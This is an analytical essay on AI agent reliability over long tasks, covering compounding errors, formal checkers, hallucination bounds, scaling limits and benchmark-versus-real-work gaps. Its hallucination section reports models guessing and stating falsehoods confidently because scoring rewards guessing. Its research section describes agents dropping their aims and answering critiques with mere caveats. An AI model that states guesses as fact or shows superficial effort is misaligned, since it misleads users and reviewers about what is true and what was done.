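People's success rates fall even more slowly as tasks get longer, with k at about 0.37. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded only 0.4% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, an arithmetic error that understates the gap.) People may be better at correcting their own mistakes, but the testers also differed in skill, and mixing strong and weak testers flattens the curve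 just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

### Small gains in accuracy and large gains in length

LeCun's formula can also support the case for scaling. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved it for the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s, if its accuracy per step is p:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a 69-step task about half the time. At the same success rate, it can manage 138 steps with 99.5% accuracy and 693 with 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore allows tasks ten times as long, though a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point. This is a good reason not to judge progress by short questions alone. The improvement is still not easy, because it requires removing nine errors in ten.

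Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so failures had to come from carrying out the steps. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when answering without reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of being right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although the small ones could already do each step.

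Accuracy fell as the task went on, and Sinha and colleagues found two causes by editing the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every earlier answer, models still did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost none of this decline. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and it fell more as they added more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to produce the likeliest continuation of a text may make more mistakes when the text already contains many. Making the models larger did not eliminate self-conditioning.

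Self-conditioning breaks the independence assumption, but it doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, because it starts only after the first mistake. That chance depends only on the model's accuracy when every earlier step was correct. Self-conditioning does damage on tasks where one mistake would have been acceptable, because it makes further mistakes more likely and recovery harder.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. It also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If any uncorrected error makes the total wrong, GPT-5's figure implies about one such error in 10,000 steps.

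The task leaves out most of what makes real work difficult, such as choosing between many possible actions, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real tasks. But they also found self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks. The experiment is good evidence that the models of 2025 could understand a long task and still fail it, which also fits their failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

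### Are failures on long tasks random or systematic?

How much a second attempt helps depends on whether the agent makes the same mistake again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer on every run, and mostly variance if it gives a different wrong answer each time. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question.

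The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question had clearly more incoherent errors than shorter runs, but almost the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

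The result for size is less worrying than it sounds, because a model's incoherence on this measure can rise as the model gets more accurate. On SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which software tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a given test with probability q, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). The incoherent share of the error is the variance divided by the error, which is q. A model that improves from never passing the test to passing half the time therefore goes from 0% to 50% incoherent. A similar effect could explain why larger models looked less coherent on the hardest questions, although the researchers used a different formula there. It doesn't explain the effect of length, because longer and shorter runs were about equally accurate.

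Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That is a broad conclusion to draw from exam questions and bug fixes by models from 2025. Their finding that repetition can reduce random errors is more useful for understanding long tasks. Averaging o4-mini's answers over several runs reduced the variance in proportion to the number of runs and left the bias unchanged. An agent can average several answers to a question, but it usually can't undo an action and retry it repeatedly. The researchers make the same point, and expect variance to build up over a task unless something corrects it.

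### What a checker changes

Suppose an agent can get back on track after a mistake. At each step, it goes wrong with probability e if it is on track and recovers with probability r if it isn't. Over a long task, its chance of being on track at any moment settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. With e = 1% and r = 20%, that is about 95%, whether the task has 500 steps or 5,000. Miranda proposes testing whether such a model fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, but does not report results.

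A perfect checker helps more, because it rejects every wrong step before the agent builds on it. If each attempt at a step fails with probability e, the agent needs 1/(1 − e) attempts per step on average. An agent that fails half the time needs two attempts per step, so a task of 500 steps takes about 1,000 attempts. A longer task takes proportionately more attempts, but the chance of finishing it no longer falls sharply. This holds only if the agent can eventually do every step and failed attempts do no harm.

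If the checker misses a share m of the errors, the chance that an accepted step is wrong is

$$\frac{em}{1-e(1-m)}$$

With 99% accuracy per step and a checker that misses one error in ten, about one accepted step in 1,000 is wrong. The chance of completing a 500-step task without an error rises from 0.7% to 60%. Errors still compound, though about ten times more slowly, and a 30,000-step task would almost certainly contain one. Very long tasks therefore need a checker that misses almost no errors.

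### A very long proof

Mathematicians have such a checker in Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used it to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems in the final proof.

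If the agents had had a 99% chance of getting each theorem right and nobody had checked their work, the chance that all 29,500 were right would have been about one in 10¹²⁹. A 50% chance would have required an error rate of about one theorem in 43,000. The agents made mistakes far more often than that. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, records many errors, including false statements and cancellations on the wrong side of an equation.

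These mistakes did not accumulate, partly because of how the agents divided the work. They used Prove2Me, a platform that arranges a project as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026). Each proof relies only on the statements below it, so an agent could fail at one proof many times without affecting the others. But Lean can't determine whether an unproved statement is true, and agents could have wasted days building on a false one, so other agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone worked on it. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false lemma, but another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. If both had missed the error, it would have wasted time but not made the final theorem wrong, because nobody could have proved the lemma.

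Lean alone was not enough. In earlier attempts, the agents had some success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, whose map of dependencies showed the agents what to prove next. Sceptics could fairly say that long projects still overwhelm agents unless someone organises the work for them, but here ordinary software organised it, and people gave only occasional advice on priorities.

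Lean can also help with problems that have no known proof. The start-up Axiom has built a prover that translates a problem into Lean and develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. According to Axiom's founding mathematician, Ken Ono, cited in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the prover has sometimes produced a complete, verified proof for an open research problem by itself in about 24 hours.

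Axiom's work exposed errors in the published human arguments, most of them minor. Mathematicians had evidently reached a correct theorem even though their thousands of pages of argument contained mistakes. One error doesn't always ruin a long piece of human work either, because small gaps in an argument are often easy to repair.

The Fermat project refutes the claim that a system that writes one token at a time must fail at long tasks. The agents wrote about six billion tokens. LeCun's formula gives the chance of writing all of them without an error, but the project didn't require that.

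### Work without a checker

The Fermat agents were translating a published version of Wiles's proof, so they started with a theorem known to be true and a rough plan for proving it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a grant to formalise the same proof, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In most long projects, the plan itself may be wrong, and no program can detect that.

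Software is an intermediate case, since tests catch many errors but not all. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Building Linux is a demanding test, and this result shows that long projects can succeed without formal proof. But a compiler that passes this test can still mistranslate some other program.

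There is less reason for optimism about tasks with weaker feedback. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that failures grow disproportionately as tasks get longer, and that adding more scaffolding doesn't consistently help. The papers go back to 2023, so many of the models are old. The finding about scaffolding is still a useful warning, because software that makes an agent repeat or review its work helps only if it can distinguish good work from bad.

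A person can check an agent's work where no program can. If an agent is 99% accurate per step, it completes a block of 50 steps without error about 60% of the time. A reviewer who caught every error and sent faulty blocks back would need to check about 17 blocks to get ten good ones. Those ten would make up a 500-step task, which the agent would almost never complete without error on its own. Real reviewers miss some errors, and reading the work may take as long as doing it. The method also fails if a block contains an irreversible action, such as a payment or an email to a client, unless the agent has to wait for approval before taking it.

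## Is there an error rate that models cannot get below?

Checking an agent's work takes time, so it matters whether better models will eventually need less checking. Three theoretical arguments suggest that the error rate has a lower limit above zero. One comes from logic, one from the statistics of training text and one from the cost of compute.

### The diagonal argument

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Ziwei Xu and colleagues, argues that no model can avoid hallucinations entirely. The proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

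For any collection of models that a computer could list one by one, even an infinite one, we can also list all possible questions. We can then define the correct answers so that they contradict model 1 on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on down the diagonal. The table shows this for three models and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
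| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **yes** | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list gets at least one answer wrong, regardless of its size or training. Xu and colleagues then show that each model gets infinitely many answers wrong, and that the same is true of any computable model.

The proof puts no lower limit on how often a model errs. In the table, each model is wrong only on the diagonal. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which gives a version of the same proof, notes that the correct answers to all the other questions can be anything. Even infinitely many errors can be extremely rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of two but only 20 among the first million whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem and argues that,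 with enough good training data, the chance of meeting one of these errors can be made as small as we like.

The correct answers in the proof are also unusual because they depend on the models' outputs, whereas the capital of France does not. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports the theorem but acknowledges that it needs a truth defined outside the set of models. There are natural questions that no program can always answer correctly, such as whether any other given program will eventually stop. But a model can reply that it doesn't know, and the theorem counts this as an error only because it requires the model to match the correct answer.

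*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models can't eliminate their own hallucinations and therefore need outside help, such as retrieval (looking up documents before answering) and human review. This is good advice, but it doesn't follow from the proof, because a model with a search engine and a fixed database is still a computer program, so the theorem covers it too. Retrieval helps by making errors rarer, and the theorem doesn't rule out making them rarer in a model on its own.

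### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a more useful argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, because it estimates how often a model will err. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose there are |V| valid statements and |E| plausible false ones. A test consists half of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half of falsehoods chosen at random. The test uses the model as a classifier, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If this classifier has an error rate of err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of falsehoods in what the model writes is at least

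$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text.

To prove this, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a share x of the falsehoods and wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share y of the training text. The model gives each accepted falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have at least x. It must give all the statements the classifier rejects a total probability of about y, to within δ. The valid ones can hold at most |V|/|E| of that, since each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on falsehoods. The model's total probability on falsehoods is therefore at least x + y − |V|/|E| − δ, where x + y is twice the classifier's error rate because valid statements and falsehoods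 each make up half the test.

For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. If the classifier is wrong 15% of the time and δ is 2%, at least 27.7% of the birthdays the model writes will be false.

Birthdays are hard for a language model to get right because they follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts like these, a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The model has seen those facts, but their share indicates how many other facts the data leave out. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we collected more text, roughly one in five new mentions would probably be of someone whose birthday was not in the original collection. A model trained to imitate such text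 will write about these people too, and will have to make up their birthdays.

Other errors have no such minimum rate. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Spelling follows rules, so a better model, or one line of code, can count the letters correctly.

The bound applies to a model that closely imitates its training text. A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it imitates human writing very badly, so its δ is close to 1 and the formula allows an error rate of zero. Developers can move a model in that direction after pretraining by teaching it to abstain when unsure. Kalai and colleagues point out that their analysis also covers models that search for documents. But if a document the model retrieves contains the right birthday, telling true dates from false ones becomes easy, so the classifier's error rate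 falls and the lower bound falls with it.

The definition of a fact also matters. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is anything that the source of the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated something true that was missing from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper extends the framework to include prompts and the option to abstain. It can also count only falsehoods as errors, which is closer to what users care about.

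### Why models guess

If models can learn to abstain, we need another explanation for why they still make things up. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. For example, someone who guessed the birthdays of 365 strangers would get about one right and 364 wrong on average, and would still be expected to score higher than someone who abstained.

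A penalty changes this. If each wrong answer costs λ points, the expected score from guessing is

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%, and nine points raises it to 90%.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points | Abstain |
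|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0 |

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting 10 right. Under ordinary scoring, which counts only correct answers, the guessing model scores 70 and the abstaining model scores 60. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the guessing model's score falls to 40, while the abstaining model's stays at 60.

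Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored rather than add more hallucination tests, which developers can ignore. The incentive they describe is real, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on how models work. It is less clear how much of the problem this incentive explains, because developers also train models on human preferences and other signals. A penalty for wrong answers also works only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be wrong, which the agents in the Princeton study did badly.

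### Measured rates

Models can do better on short factual questions. When OpenAI announced the paper in September 2025, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions with short answers. The last two columns show each model's score under the rules above, out of a possible 100.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score, no penalty | Score, lose 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
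| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 |

An ordinary leaderboard, which ranks models by accuracy, would put o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many false answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on more than half the questions and still got nearly as many right. Abstaining at random would have roughly halved its share of right answers, so it evidently abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong. It was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

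Published "hallucination rates" need careful reading. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first, answering about 53% of the questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 88%. That rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those and abstained on the rest, so about 41% of all its responses were wrong.

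Both tests use hard questions and don't let models look anything up, so they overstate how often most users will see a false answer. They also predate the models of 2026, and are better evidence of how much abstention can change an error rate than of how high the rate is now.

### The cost of compute

In *The Wall Confronting Large Language Models* (2025), the physicists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi accept that errors can keep falling, but argue from scaling laws that reaching scientific standards of reliability would take an impossibly large amount of compute. If error is proportional to compute raised to the power −a, cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times as much compute. The table compares three exponents.

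| Exponent a | Compute to halve the error | Compute to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.154 | about 90 times | about 3 million times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |

Averaging independent measurements gives an exponent of 0.5, which means that 100 times as many measurements make the random error ten times smaller. Language models improve much more slowly with scale. The middle row follows from the fitted Chinchilla formula if developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, and it applies only to the part of the loss that scaling can remove. Even three million times the compute of a current training run is infeasible.

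So compute alone won't make models ten times as accurate by this measure. But the calculation holds the training method fixed, and a better method reaches the same loss with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that rate, better algorithms would cut the compute needed by a factor of ten billion in 17 to 22 years.

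Some estimates are far higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, puts the gain at 16 to 60 times a year, which would shorten the wait to between six and eight years. But it measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing model's performance. That may be much easier than reaching a new level, and nobody knows whether either rate will last that long. The wall therefore depends heavily on how fast research is assumed to progress, but these figures don't show that models will get past it.

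An apparent floor can also be temporary. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) argues that a flat stretch in a scaling curve may apply only to one task or one range of budgets. If longer training restores the earlier slope, a temporary bottleneck probably caused the flat stretch. The evidence for a real floor is better if quite different designs all level off at the same point, provided researchers have tested them over a wide enough range of compute.

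### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat for three years and then fell steeply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a November 2026 analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI had measured for its models on its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. METR gives a range of roughly four to ten for this ratio, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

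A standard scaling law predicts a slowdown. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gives a similar but less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use spare computing capacity all at once. If that is right, the fast decline will end when the backlog runs out.

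Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies use different data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

Part of the bend could also come from measurement. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the earlier trend look flatter than it was. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026 itself. That year, Microsoft also reported a loss of 0.819 on the same data for its MAI-2 model, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

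The acceleration seriously weakens the case for a wall, because it shows that the curve can bend downwards after years of slow progress. It is much weaker evidence that a floor on errors is disappearing. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody knows how much of its test data is inherently unpredictable, so nobody knows how far the loss can fall.

### What lower loss means for rare errors

Loss can also barely change while models improve enormously, as happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Loss measures only the pretrained model, so it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI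 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses of about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

The connection is weaker still for rare errors. Suppose one token in every 1,000 determines whether a program works, and a model gives the correct token a probability of 99%. If that rises to 99.9%, the model makes a tenth as many of these mistakes. But the loss on that token falls by only about 0.009, and the average over all 1,000 tokens falls by 0.000009, far too little to see in OpenAI's chart. The model could also get much better at predicting the other 999 tokens and still make the same mistake as often as before.

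This undermines the compute argument as well, since a tenfold cut in serious errors doesn't require a tenfold cut in loss. But it also means that users can't infer from the steep fall in 2026 that models have become reliable. They have to count the errors, which takes many trials when errors are rare. If a model completes n independent tasks without a mistake, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Rabanser and colleagues think some autonomous work would require 99.999% reliability. To establish that at the same confidence, a model would have to complete about 300,000 representative tasks without a failure.

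## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

The most direct way to count an agent's errors is to follow it through real tasks. OpenAI has tried this with its own research staff, who use agents throughout the day to write code, run experiments and monitor training. It reported the results in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and in a November report with the same title.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

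For the September report, OpenAI had an agent classify past tasks as successes or failures. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Leaving these out can bias the success rate in either direction. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

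OpenAI updated the method for November and counted only tasks that agents finished without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

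Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's summary, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows for communication, analysis and infrastructure cover broad categories, while the others cover specific tasks.

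| Kind of work | Success without help (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Communication | 69 |
| Analysis | 58 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29 |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25 |

Because of this spread, the average success rate can change even if the agents don't. If agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks in the bottom row, a team that delegated only bottom-row tasks would see an average of 25%. If the team then switched 39% of the work to monitoring, the average would rise to 46%. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in the agents.

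The shift in tasks could also have hidden progress. In September, OpenAI reported that staff were delegating more long and high-level tasks. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). People who delegate that much are probably handing over tasks they would once have kept. A shift towards easy work would have to be very large to double the success rate in one band and nearly triple it in the other, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

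The September report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company put unaided success on four-to-eight-hour tasks at 35%. The two statements are compatible because the definition requires only that the system can do such tasks with direction, not that it usually succeeds alone. Meeting the definition therefore does not show that the system is reliable.

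### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents have a time horizon of about 16 minutes at 80% success, and that the horizon is nine minutes for agents at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI estimate already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

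To estimate the horizon from benchmarks, Naam uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. This gives about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons at those companies. Naam finds an even larger discrepancy, of more than 100 times, for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research.

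The nine-hour figure is an extrapolation. On METR's chart of 80% horizons, as Naam presents it, the longest is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times as long as 16 minutes, but the agents OpenAI used in October included newer models.

A larger problem is that the two sides count different people's working time. METR says that its two-hour tasks are ones that a new hire or freelancer with little or no knowledge of the project could complete in two hours. Someone who knows the project may be much faster. Suppose a bug takes a newcomer five hours to fix and a regular team member half an hour. METR would record it as a five-hour task, but an estimate based on the regular team member would put it in the half-hour group.

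Naam acknowledges this difference and notes that estimates of it go as high as tenfold, but replies that the gaps are much larger. That is correct, but a tenfold correction would still shrink OpenAI's gap from 33 times to 3.3 and Google's from 41 times to 4.1. The full correction applies only if the companies' estimates assume a worker with expert knowledge, and OpenAI describes its measure simply as the estimated time a human would take.

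Real requests are also less clear than benchmark tasks. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* describes Human-in-Loop-Bench, which removes information from programming and database tasks or adds contradictions to them, so that the agent has to ask a simulated user for clarification. With complete information, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. When they had to notice the problem and ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

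An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to tasks like these. If 10% of requests are impossible as written, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts for this and says the uncertainty in the adjustment hardly affects the conclusions. Whether to adjust depends on the purpose. A test of programming ability should exclude ambiguous requests, but a company that wants to replace an employee should include them, because a good employee would ask what the manager meant.

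Counting any help as a failure lowers OpenAI's figures too. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. If that share still held in October, the 35% success rate without help would rise to more than 70% if assisted successes counted. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method in between, and an intervention could be a one-line clarification or an hour of repairs. Leaving out assisted successes is fair for the comparison with benchmarks, since METR's agents also work without help, but it is less fair as a description of how useful the agents are.

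Finally, 80% is a demanding threshold for data whose success rates lie well below it. If s is the success rate on tasks of length t, METR's curve has the form

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = a - b\log_2 t$$

We can find a and b from OpenAI's two October figures by treating the bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The line then crosses 50% at about two hours and 13 minutes and 80% at 16 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since only Naam's estimate includes an adjustment. But the calculation shows that "16 minutes" and "nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks" can describe the same agents.

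The gap is somewhat smaller at a 50% success rate. With METR's average slope, an 80% horizon of nine hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 44 hours, which is 20 times the two hours and 13 minutes at OpenAI. A tenfold correction for working time would leave a factor of two. So the gap at OpenAI is probably between twofold and about thirtyfold. The range is wide mainly because we don't know how fast the person in OpenAI's estimates works. Asking researchers to time themselves on a sample of the tasks they delegate would narrow the range considerably.

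No single conversion factor between benchmark results and real work will fit every kind of work. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. It also notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. If price is a reasonable guide to how long a job takes, length may not be what makes real jobs hard for a model.

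### Work that a client or a colleague has to accept

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) compares benchmark performance with real jobs more directly than time horizons do. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

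This is the best evidence that the gains extend beyond exam-style questions. Changes in what people delegate to agents don't affect the measure either, because the researchers chose the projects. But the client would still have been worse off with the agent's version of most projects. Freelance projects also suit agents better than many jobs do, since a freelancer usually starts with a written brief and no knowledge of the client's company. Artificial Analysis' test AA-Briefcase uses longer office projects that depend on knowledge shared within a company. Arachne Mag reports that the best model on it, Claude Fable 5, completed 3% of the tasks.

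Programming benchmarks usually accept any code that passes the tests, but software projects have stricter requirements. In 2026, METR asked maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review agents' solutions to SWE-bench problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. The agents were from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to revise their code after the review, as a human contributor normally would. The result is therefore better evidence about whether code that passes the tests is finished work than about what agents could do with feedback.

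Security is one requirement that ordinary tests can miss. SusVibes, another benchmark in Arachne Mag's list, checks whether code is secure as well as whether it works. The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in the programming tool Cursor, produced working code for 72.6% of the tasks but met the security requirements on only 29%. Many of the insecure versions would have seemed fine to a user who checked only whether the program ran.

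Research is even harder to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes a test by a team that includes several researchers from the Princeton reliability study. The team gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both.

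The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They used other AI systems to review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the objections the experts later made. The agents responded to the AI reviews mainly by adding caveats.

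Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that agents had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. The unspent budgets and abandoned plans are better evidence than the reviewers' verdicts, because they are recorded in the agents' logs. They also show a failure that benchmarks with a quick check would rarely reveal. On those benchmarks, an agent can rerun a test until it passes, so it is clear when to continue. Without such a test, an agent with an unpromising result has to decide whether the idea or the experiment was bad.

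### More code, few more releases

If AI agents were doing much more useful work, programmers should be producing more software. Demirer, Yang and Musolff (2026) studied 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Arachne Mag reports that they found AI agents increased coding activity by 180%, but increased product releases by only 30% and had no appreciable effect on app usage.

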